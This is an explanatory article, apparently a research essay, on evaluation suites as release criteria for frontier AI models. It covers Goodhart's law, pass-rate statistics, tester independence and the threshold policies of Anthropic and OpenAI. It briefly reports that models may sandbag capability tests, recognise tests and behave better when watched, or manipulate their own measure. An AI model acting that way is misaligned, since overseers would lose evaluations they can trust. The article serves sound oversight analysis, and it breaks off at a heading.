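# Evaluation suites as release criteria for AI models, and how the criteria get gamed

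## What a release criterion is, and how it can mislead

A release criterion for an AI model is a rule about which test results the model must achieve before its developer may release it. The tests are called evaluations, or evals. Each eval is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to measure something the model can do or tends to do. A developer runs many evals on each candidate model, and together they make up the evaluation suite. Some are launch-blocking, meaning that a bad result stops the release, while the developer only tracks the others.

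AI developers have published rules of this kind for severe risks, such as models helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the model evaluation organisation METR, dates the first such policy to September 2023. Twenty companies have promised one since the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, and METR had found twelve published policies by December 2025. Nine of these set conditions for halting a deployment, which make a safety policy a release criterion. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all of the Forum's members now have a policy, though setting the thresholds and judging which safeguards suffice can still be hard.

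So the meaning of a pass matters a good deal. A test score is a proxy for something nobody can observe directly, such as how a model will behave with millions of users, and it can be a poor proxy for several ordinary reasons.

### From checkpoint to release

During training, engineers periodically save versions of a model, called checkpoints. When a checkpoint looks good enough to ship, it becomes the candidate and testers begin evaluating it.

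For severe risks, developers usually start with the lightest assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three grades. The lightest takes days and compares the candidate on automated tests with an older model that the developer has already judged safe. If the candidate is weaker on all of them, the assessment can stop there. If it is close to a level of concern, experts identify the steps at which an attacker would get stuck, such as laboratory technique, and testers check whether the model gets people past them. This second grade takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. The heaviest grade simulates a large part of the threat by having novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the real process, some with the model and some without.

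The developer then compares the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which its policy requires stronger safeguards. If the model crosses a threshold, the release normally moves to a second stage, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The developer adds safeguards (training the model to refuse, monitoring, restricted access), measures how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) adds that developers should test these safeguards under realistic conditions.

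Someone then decides whether to release the model. At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results before a deployment. The Frontier Model Forum says the people who decide have authority to make the go/no-go call, formal responsibility for the remaining risk, and the standing to "balance competing organizational priorities". That standing can allow an override, because the person who reads the test result may also weigh it against a launch date. Whether a failed test blocks a release depends on what that person is allowed to do next. After release, the developer reports its safety tests in a public document called a system card.

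Training often continues during testing, so the checkpoint that passes may differ from the model the developer releases. Some developers test a checkpoint close to the final model and use automated metrics to confirm that later changes were small, but the Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable.

### The parts of a written criterion

For example, a company that sells an agent (a model that carries out tasks on a customer's computer) does not want the agent to delete files unasked. "The agent must be safe with files" is too vague a criterion, because almost any result would satisfy it. A criterion that could stop a release needs seven parts.

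| Part | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | The agent deletes files unasked in fewer than 1% of the tasks that customers give it |
| Test and elicitation effort | 300 tasks drawn at random from a pool the training team has never seen, with the product's real tools, including tasks where deleting a file is a tempting shortcut |
| Metric | The share of tasks in which any file disappears without a request, counted from the system's log |
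| Threshold | Zero failures, written down before the first run |
| Decision rule | One failure blocks the release; a repaired candidate faces new tasks, and the testers record every candidate they try |
| Owner | A named executive outside the product team |
| Exceptions | Written reasons, approval from above the owner, an entry in the system card and a date for the retest |

Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out a model's best performance, and it is the part that written policies most often lack. METR found it in seven of the twelve policies. The five without it include those of xAI and Magic, which METR also singles out for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. This is a problem because readers can conclude little from a low score without knowing how hard testers tried to raise it. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match the effort a realistic adversary would make and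 then leave a margin, since people often find better prompts and tools within months of a launch.

Developers argue about the threshold. Fixing it in advance stops a team from moving it after seeing the score, and the Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason to write down methods and scoring rules before testing. It also warns that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only by running it, so a plan fixed beforehand may bind them to a bad test. Anthropic's doubt goes further. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) notes that the company concedes, in the third version of its safety policy, that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Both worries are fair, but they justify changing a test openly, with a date and a reason, rather than quietly after a bad result.

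A decision rule matters most when the results disagree. In 2024, OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of its model GPT-4o against thresholds it had registered beforehand. The voice version was rated low risk, while the text version "marginally" crossed into medium, and OpenAI gave medium as the headline rating. Samadi objects that people repeat such a label more widely than the mixed evidence behind it. That is true, but readers can at least check a rule that takes the worse of two results.

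### Four kinds of criterion, and two directions of cheating

Developers apply release criteria to four different properties. Quality criteria cover how good the product is, such as whether it writes working code or whether users prefer it to the previous version. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* distinguishes these commercial tests from safety tests. Dangerous-capability criteria cover what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. Safeguard criteria cover how hard it is to get past the protections. Behaviour criteria cover what the model does of its own accord, such as lying to a user or exceeding its permissions.

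A model fails a dangerous-capability test by scoring high, but fails a quality or behaviour test by scoring low. A developer that wants to ship is therefore tempted to get low scores on dangerous-capability tests and high scores on the others.

A team has to work for a flattering result on a behaviour test, either by training the candidate on similar scenarios until it behaves well in them or by trying several versions and keeping the best. On a capability test, where the flattering result is a low score, doing less is enough, because short prompts, few attempts and no tools all hold the score down. A team that runs out of time will therefore get a reassuring score without cheating. This is a serious weakness of rule-out evaluations, the tests meant to show that a model is still below a capability threshold. Safeguard tests share the weakness, even though a high score is the good outcome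 there, because any protection looks strong if the people attacking it make little effort.

The model can distort results too. The Frontier Model Forum lists deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging", among the causes of a low capability score that testers should rule out. A model that recognises a test could also behave better than it otherwise would.

### Testing with and without safeguards

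A refusal passes a safeguard test, but on a capability test it is a missing answer, which a grader may count as ignorance. One run on the finished product therefore cannot measure both safeguards and capability. If the model gives no useful reply about nerve agents, the tester does not know whether it is unable to answer or is refusing to.

The Frontier Model Forum divides evaluations into two kinds. Developers run maximal capability evaluations before adding safeguards, and may use every available tool, including further training of the model. They run safeguard evaluations afterwards, and should repeat them whenever they change the safeguards, train the model further or give it a new tool. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models from outside, reached a similar view from its own experience. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it asks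 for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse requests, alongside the version that will ship, and for the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) considers four combinations of capability and refusal. A model that lacks dangerous capabilities and refuses dangerous requests is likely safe to release, even if anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the model). If it lacks the capabilities but complies with the requests, it may still be safe, but the developer has learned that its refusal training is weak before a more capable model depends on it. A model with dangerous capabilities that refuses reliably may be fit for release through the developer's own servers, provided the weights are kept private and strongly protected against theft.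 A model that has the capabilities and complies is not fit for any release until its safeguards improve.

They also tried the scheme on four models of the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. To measure compliance, they had a model rewrite the questions as open-ended requests and kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 70 to 75% on the chemistry questions, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with half of the unsafe requests and the other three models with 10 to 15%.

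Bowen and colleagues illustrate how the same data can support different release decisions. If 60% on chemistry is too high, GPT-4o needs stronger safeguards before any deployment, but if up to 80% is acceptable, all four models may be suitable for release. A developer that chose its threshold after seeing such a table could choose whether its model passed. The compliance figures also rest on few answers, since 10 to 15% of 39 requests is four to six.

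A review of company practice in early 2025 found that most developers reported results with safeguards or without them, but not both. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards on. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without specifying how rarely it refused, and published no results for the safeguarded models. OpenAI reported both for o1.

Bowen and colleagues themselves raise a decent objection to all this. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, needs only one sound argument, so if the model can't do the dangerous thing, its refusals don't matter. They answer that refusal rates help a developer plan for the next model. A better answer for the current release is that capability tests only establish a lower limit on what a model can do. A model that failed a dangerous task in testing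 may still be able to do it, so refusal rates are worth measuring even when the capability tests find nothing dangerous.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". That version gives a developer little idea of what to fix.

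*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator with a goal *G* that it cannot observe and a metric *M* that it can. The regulator chooses a cut-off *c* and accepts whatever has *M* ≥ *c*. A release criterion has the same structure, with a release committee as the regulator, although for a dangerous capability the condition is *M* ≤ *c*. The paper then distinguishes four mechanisms by which the link between *M* and *G* fails.

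In the regressional variant, choosing the highest score also selects for luck. In the simplest model, *M* = *G* + noise, so a very high *M* probably reflects both a good *G* and lucky noise. If a team runs an honesty test on many checkpoints and ships the top scorer, at 6 points above average, and if true honesty and noise both follow a normal curve and vary by the same amount, the best estimate is that this checkpoint is 3 points more honest than average. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that no choice of metric avoids this. It is still the mildest of the four variants, because the top scorer is better on average and the team can discount for noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* shows when it stops being mild. If the errors have much heavier tails than the goal, so that huge errors are more common than huge merit, then a higher *M* goes with a lower *G* among the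 very best scores. A leaked answer key could produce an error of that sort, and the top-scoring model may simply be the one that saw the answers.

The extremal variant occurs when a score moves outside the range in which anyone checked what it meant. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can withstand. A biology test on which every recent model scores near 100% has the same problem. It may have tracked the danger well among weaker models, but a developer can no longer infer from two near-perfect scores that a new model is about as risky as the last one.

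In the causal variant, the people in charge change the metric without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the example of answer length. Long answers may tend to be good because informative replies run long, but selecting for length makes answers longer without making them better. A release team could make the same mistake with safety. If safe replies in past tests usually opened with an apology, and the team trains the candidate to apologise, the automated grader may mark more replies as safe even though dangerous instructions still follow the apology.

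The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, the observation from social science that people corrupt the indicators by which others judge them. The second party could be a product team under deadline that knows the fifty scenarios in the behaviour test and writes training examples around them. It might also be the model itself, though in 2022 *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* treated a model that manipulates its own measure as a future possibility, beyond the systems it studied.

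*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be useful and that the regressional one doesn't feel like what Goodhart was talking about. The second objection seems right as a reading of Goodhart, since he was writing about policy pressure and noise occurs without it. The categories are still useful for release decisions because they call for different fixes. More test runs reduce noise, but they don't help if a product team has read the questions.

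### How often a bad model passes

How many runs are enough? Suppose the company with the file-deleting agent had settled for 100 tasks and required zero failures. That sounds strict. Now suppose that the candidate in fact deletes something unasked in 2% of tasks, which over a million tasks comes to 20,000 incidents. Its chance of getting through one task cleanly is 0.98, and its chance of getting through all 100 is

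0.98^100 ≈ 0.13.

So a model that the company would never knowingly ship passes about one time in eight.

Retries make this worse, because the rule doesn't forbid the team from training another checkpoint and testing again. Suppose ten candidates each fail 2% of the time, so that each has about a 13% chance of passing the test. If their results are independent, the chance that all ten fail the test is (1 − 0.13)^10, or about 24%, and the chance that at least one passes is about 76%. The company can then ship a model with a record of 100 out of 100, even though it is no better than the other candidates. If the system card leaves out the failed candidates, an outside reader can't tell whether the model is safe or passed by luck. Running one model ten times and reporting the best run gives the same 76%.

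After *n* runs without a failure, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which statisticians approximate as 3/*n*. A hundred clean runs therefore bound the failure rate at about 3%. Three hundred bound it at about 1%, which still allows about 10,000 deletions in a million tasks.

A company that retries with new candidates needs more clean runs from each one. To keep the chance of releasing a model that fails 2% of the time to at most 5%, it needs 149 clean runs if it tests one candidate, and 262 from each if it allows itself ten. The decision rule in the table therefore requires testers to record every candidate, because nobody can judge how strong the evidence from a pass is without knowing how many candidates were tested.

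A strict rule also blocks some good models. An agent that deletes a file once in a thousand tasks is ten times better than the company's claim requires, yet it fails the 300-run test 26% of the time. The engineers will correctly blame bad luck and ask for a retest. If the company grants retests only after failures, it is again selecting lucky runs. A better rule allows for bad luck in advance. Allowing one failure in 475 runs supports the same 1% bound and blocks the good agent only about 8% of the time.

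These figures all assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Ten tasks repeated ten times each are not 100 independent runs. Checkpoints from one training run may well fail the same tasks, which would lower the 76%. A team that patches the exact cases that failed raises the pass rate without necessarily making the agent safer in other cases. More runs don't help if customers give the agent jobs that the test pool doesn't contain.

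### Keeping the testers apart from the developers

The people who build a model want it to ship, so the obvious remedy is to have others test it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep assessment teams separate from development teams, and some add reviewers who challenge the methods and conclusions. The Forum also describes separating the people who run the assessments from those who make the final decision, so that technical staff can judge safety without direct pressure from the project.

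This is sensible but not binding. The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' own association, and it reports what its members do or "may choose" to do. Separate teams inside one company still share a chief executive and a launch date. Testers also can't be completely separate from developers. The Forum advises them to work closely with the teams that do the last stage of training, because those teams know best how to get a strong performance out of the model. That advice is right for dangerous-capability tests, because a tester who works without their help may fail to bring out everything the model can do and report that a dangerous model is harmless.

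The same closeness is a hazard for behaviour tests, because what the training team learns about the questions can end up influencing the training. The remedy is a held-out test, which the testers keep from the people who train the model and out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends publishing some of the test questions, so that outside experts can judge the test's quality, and hiding the rest.

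Outsiders can also repeat the tests. The Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold, such as a developer's report that its model falls just below a dangerous level. Outside checks are useful in that case because a developer has far more reason to rerun a test its model narrowly failed than one it narrowly passed.

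## Anthropic's capability thresholds when the tests reach their ceiling

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the oldest of the threshold policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy paired each level of dangerous ability with a set of protections called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk below an acceptable level.

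Anthropic's release decisions therefore depended heavily on rule-out evaluations. As long as Anthropic could show that a model was below a threshold, it could ship the model with existing protections. From 2025, its models scored so high that the tests could no longer show they were below the threshold.

### Ruling a threshold out

At first Anthropic chose its tests in advance. For autonomous work, it used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. It also wanted a safety margin, so that a model would need to grow about sixfold in scale to reach the threshold.

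In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. Testers finished one round three days late because they were improving elicitation, and Anthropic responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six. In one domain, nobody had designed the tests to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but the weak elicitation is still the most worrying of them.

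Anthropic then stopped fixing its tests in advance. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that predefined tests may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. From version 2.0, the policy required "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold. This was a weaker safeguard in one respect, because fixed tests are harder to adjust to get a desired result. But Anthropic still had to argue that a model was safe before treating it as safe.

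### The precaution for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic could not make that case for a new model, Claude Opus 4. The threshold, which Anthropic now calls CB-1, concerned chemical and biological weapons of kinds that already exist. In its current wording, a model crosses it if it significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use such a weapon, where the weapon could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it released the model under the stronger ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These include classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous content), special access for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and tighter security.

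A rule-out criterion should work this way, with an inconclusive test counting against the model. This was also a fairly easy case, because Anthropic could take the precaution and still release the model.

On 14 May, the same month, Anthropic had also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was likelier to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through an employee stealing the weights. This is plausible for that threat, but when a developer changes a requirement in the month it takes effect, outsiders can't tell whether the developer could have met the old one.

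Once a company treats a threshold as crossed, its release decision depends on the safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of that name, describes a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers. After the fact, the company raised its rating of the risk from existing types of weapon, though no higher than "low".

### Saturated tests, surveys and arguments

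Anthropic's tests of AI research ability became saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the results to distinguish them. According to the blog post, even the best task-based tests were saturated by August 2026. Judging whether a model had crossed a threshold had become difficult well before then. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his AI newsletter entry *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the decision to keep that model at ASL-3 "non-trivial".

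In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its next model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a sabotage risk report, which uses several kinds of evidence to assess what harm the model might do if it had bad aims.

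As the automated tests lost their value, Anthropic relied more on expert trials, surveys of its own staff and written arguments. A staff survey is reasonable evidence, because people who work with a model all day may see it lose track of a long project, which a short benchmark would miss. But if a company asks 20 of its researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all 20 say no, this is much weaker evidence than 20 clean test runs. The researchers have used the same model for similar work, have probably discussed it with each other, and all have a stake in the launch.

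They may also be answering a different question from the one in the policy. In autumn 2026 METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR drew on interviews and informal Slack polls. Employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Over roughly the same period, the company's models improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate. Both figures could be right, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still wait for computers to finish an experiment. A survey about productivity therefore can't establish whether progress has doubled.

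Anthropic's written arguments have had a mixed reception. In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, the company rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. Arguments that rely on a model's good behaviour in tests are also weaker if the model recognises the tests, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may do so more often than the company believes.

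### Version 3.0 and the lead over competitors

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the note on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and dropped the general pledge to pause. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For CB-1, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, and recommends that every frontier developer present a strong argument that its products won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

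Two kinds of publication partly replaced the pledge. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments" and grades itself on. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company reached one goal almost three months early, after comparing an automated system for attacking its biological-weapons classifiers with the results of its public bug bounties.

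Anthropic must still delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model (one past the threshold for automating AI research), or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It must then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then match their precautions before going ahead.

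Anthropic's reason is that the danger depends on all developers together. It argues that if a careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin similarly objects to the loss of unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing sacrifices the company had made for safety, including a delay to its Mythos model.

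The list is some evidence of good intentions, but it contains no binding rule. Anthropic's argument about a race is stronger, though the company concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the pledge and added an exception in case a less careful rival caught up, but it made delay the exception instead. This matters most when the evidence about rivals is unclear, as Anthropic expects it often will be. The old pledge required the company to stop if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing, but under the lead condition it no longer has that duty when it is unsure about its rivals.

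### CB-2 and the weapons that don't exist yet

For biological and chemical weapons, the question is now whether a model crosses CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that developing such weapons currently requires. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. With the model, the team could manage everything from design to dissemination without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise need. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, and the model's contribution is judged against a world that has only the AI models of 2023.

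This wording dates from May 2026. The earlier version covered any significant help to such attackers, so the revision makes the threshold harder to cross. A model that halves the team's work but leaves it needing the specialist now falls below the threshold. Anthropic says the new text better matches the threat it is worried about. That is right if a lack of expertise is the main obstacle. But if a lack of money or failed experiments stop more teams than missing expertise does, a model could remove those obstacles without crossing CB-2.

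In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, it reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". In November it reported results from trials of Claude Mythos 5.2 with biology experts, including days of work saved and feasibility scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) reasonably asks what number would have triggered CB-2, since the policy doesn't specify one.

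Nobody can run the real experiment, since that would mean building the weapon, but the wording suggests a harmless substitute. One group of teams with recent PhDs could use the model to plan a stand-in project. A similar group could plan the same project with a leading specialist and only the AI tools of 2023. If graders who don't know which group wrote which plan rate the two about equally, the model has substituted for the specialist. Anthropic would have to decide beforehand what "about equally" means. The 2023 baseline also matters, because a comparison with last year's model would miss what earlier models had already added.

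Meanwhile, Anthropic has limited who can use its strongest models. It restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model it assessed under version 3.0, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card. It has since made restricted access a standing arrangement. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) presents two forms of one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. This is a sensible way to release a model whose risks depend on the user. But none of the policy's four thresholds covers cyberattacks, so the cyber restrictions rest on Anthropic's judgment rather than a written criterion.

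### Twice the speed of progress

Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research more often than the others.

| Version | What crosses the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A model that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Two levels: full automation of entry-level AI research, and a dramatic acceleration of progress |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Two years of 2018–2024 progress in a single year |
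| 3.1 (April 2026) | The same doubling, with the clarification that it concerns AI capabilities and not researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As before, but a steady or slowing rate doesn't count, even if progress would be far slower without AI |

A model can now cross the threshold by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost. The company can also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend, if it continues, must also seem likely to bring still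 greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which developers use three times the computing power and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so doubling the rate of progress means an 81-fold gain in one year.

Measured speed-ups have come very close to the threshold of two. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article on the threshold, notes that METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In Anthropic's example, that would be a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.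 METR's own estimate of 1.9, published in November, has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It uses an index that combines many benchmark scores, and the result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz points out that with only the public models, one could still argue that progress had not sped up apart from a single jump at Mythos, but the unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain.

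The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the data neither rule out a doubling nor prove one. Whether the threshold counts as met therefore depends heavily on the burden of proof. Version 2.0 required Anthropic to show that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, and these figures would have fallen well short of that. The current text counts the threshold as met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

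METR's findings on the remaining conditions also suggest that the threshold was crossed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. By November, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

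The July revision took effect one week before the date that METR examined. Anthropic's reason for it is sound. The threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing AI progress, and a steady overall rate of progress could hide AI's contribution if other factors offset it. But the company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it revised the wording while its models were close to the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects any developer to change a threshold that a seemingly harmless model has crossed, but would rather see the company honour it anyway. That would sometimes mean taking burdensome precautions against a harmless model, but outsiders could then trust the next threshold more.

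### Who decides, and what a crossing changes

In an amendment to the prospectus for its stock-market flotation on 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that the AI research threshold had been met. It based the finding on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier it had released Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner observes that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. He found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page, where the latest entry was still the August report.

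Acting on expectations makes sense here, because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend will learn about an acceleration late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that this had already happened to it. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report on where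 the company stands against its policy.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to release a model. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers create anyway. The Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. An annual outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

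Crossing the AI research threshold does not by itself stop a release. Anthropic plans to log and monitor all critical AI development, complete the ambitious security projects it had launched by April 2026, and test its models' behaviour more systematically. It must also obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold. Only the conditions about competitors could force a delay. Clear evidence of a lead will be hard to find, because Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the leading American companies are often a few months apart.

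Anthropic did slow down at the end of November. Mathur writes that Amodei postponed the first stage of training for the company's next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he wanted to meet a higher standard before training. Since April, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause when no rule requires it, and ending such a pause is also at the company's discretion.

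## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first published its own threshold policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. On 1 September 2026 it announced that a new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, the policy's highest level, for cyberattacks. Two days later it began releasing the model. The policy allows this because even a Critical rating only sets conditions for a release. How much the policy restricts a release therefore depends on those conditions and on who decides whether a model has met them.

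### High and Critical

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three capabilities that could lead to such harm and sets two thresholds for each.

| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering process without a human |
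| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

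A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attack that uses a flaw.

The second version dropped persuasion, the category in which GPT-4o had received its "medium" rating, because OpenAI decided that persuasion risks didn't fit its definition of severe harm. It also dropped the labels "low" and "medium", which had no practical role in the policy. OpenAI now handles persuasion through monitoring and rules for users, so a bad result on a persuasion test can no longer hold up a release under the framework.

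A High rating mainly restricts deployment. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model, and must secure the model during development. For cybersecurity, OpenAI must also protect against the model's own misbehaviour before using the model widely inside the company. For self-improvement, the only specific requirement at High is stronger security.

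A Critical rating restricts development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Under the framework's table of requirements, OpenAI must "halt further development", but only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes safeguards for High models at length but contains no equivalent for Critical ones. OpenAI had therefore set the Critical threshold in advance without specifying the safeguards a model would need once it reached that threshold.

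### From test scores to the chief executive

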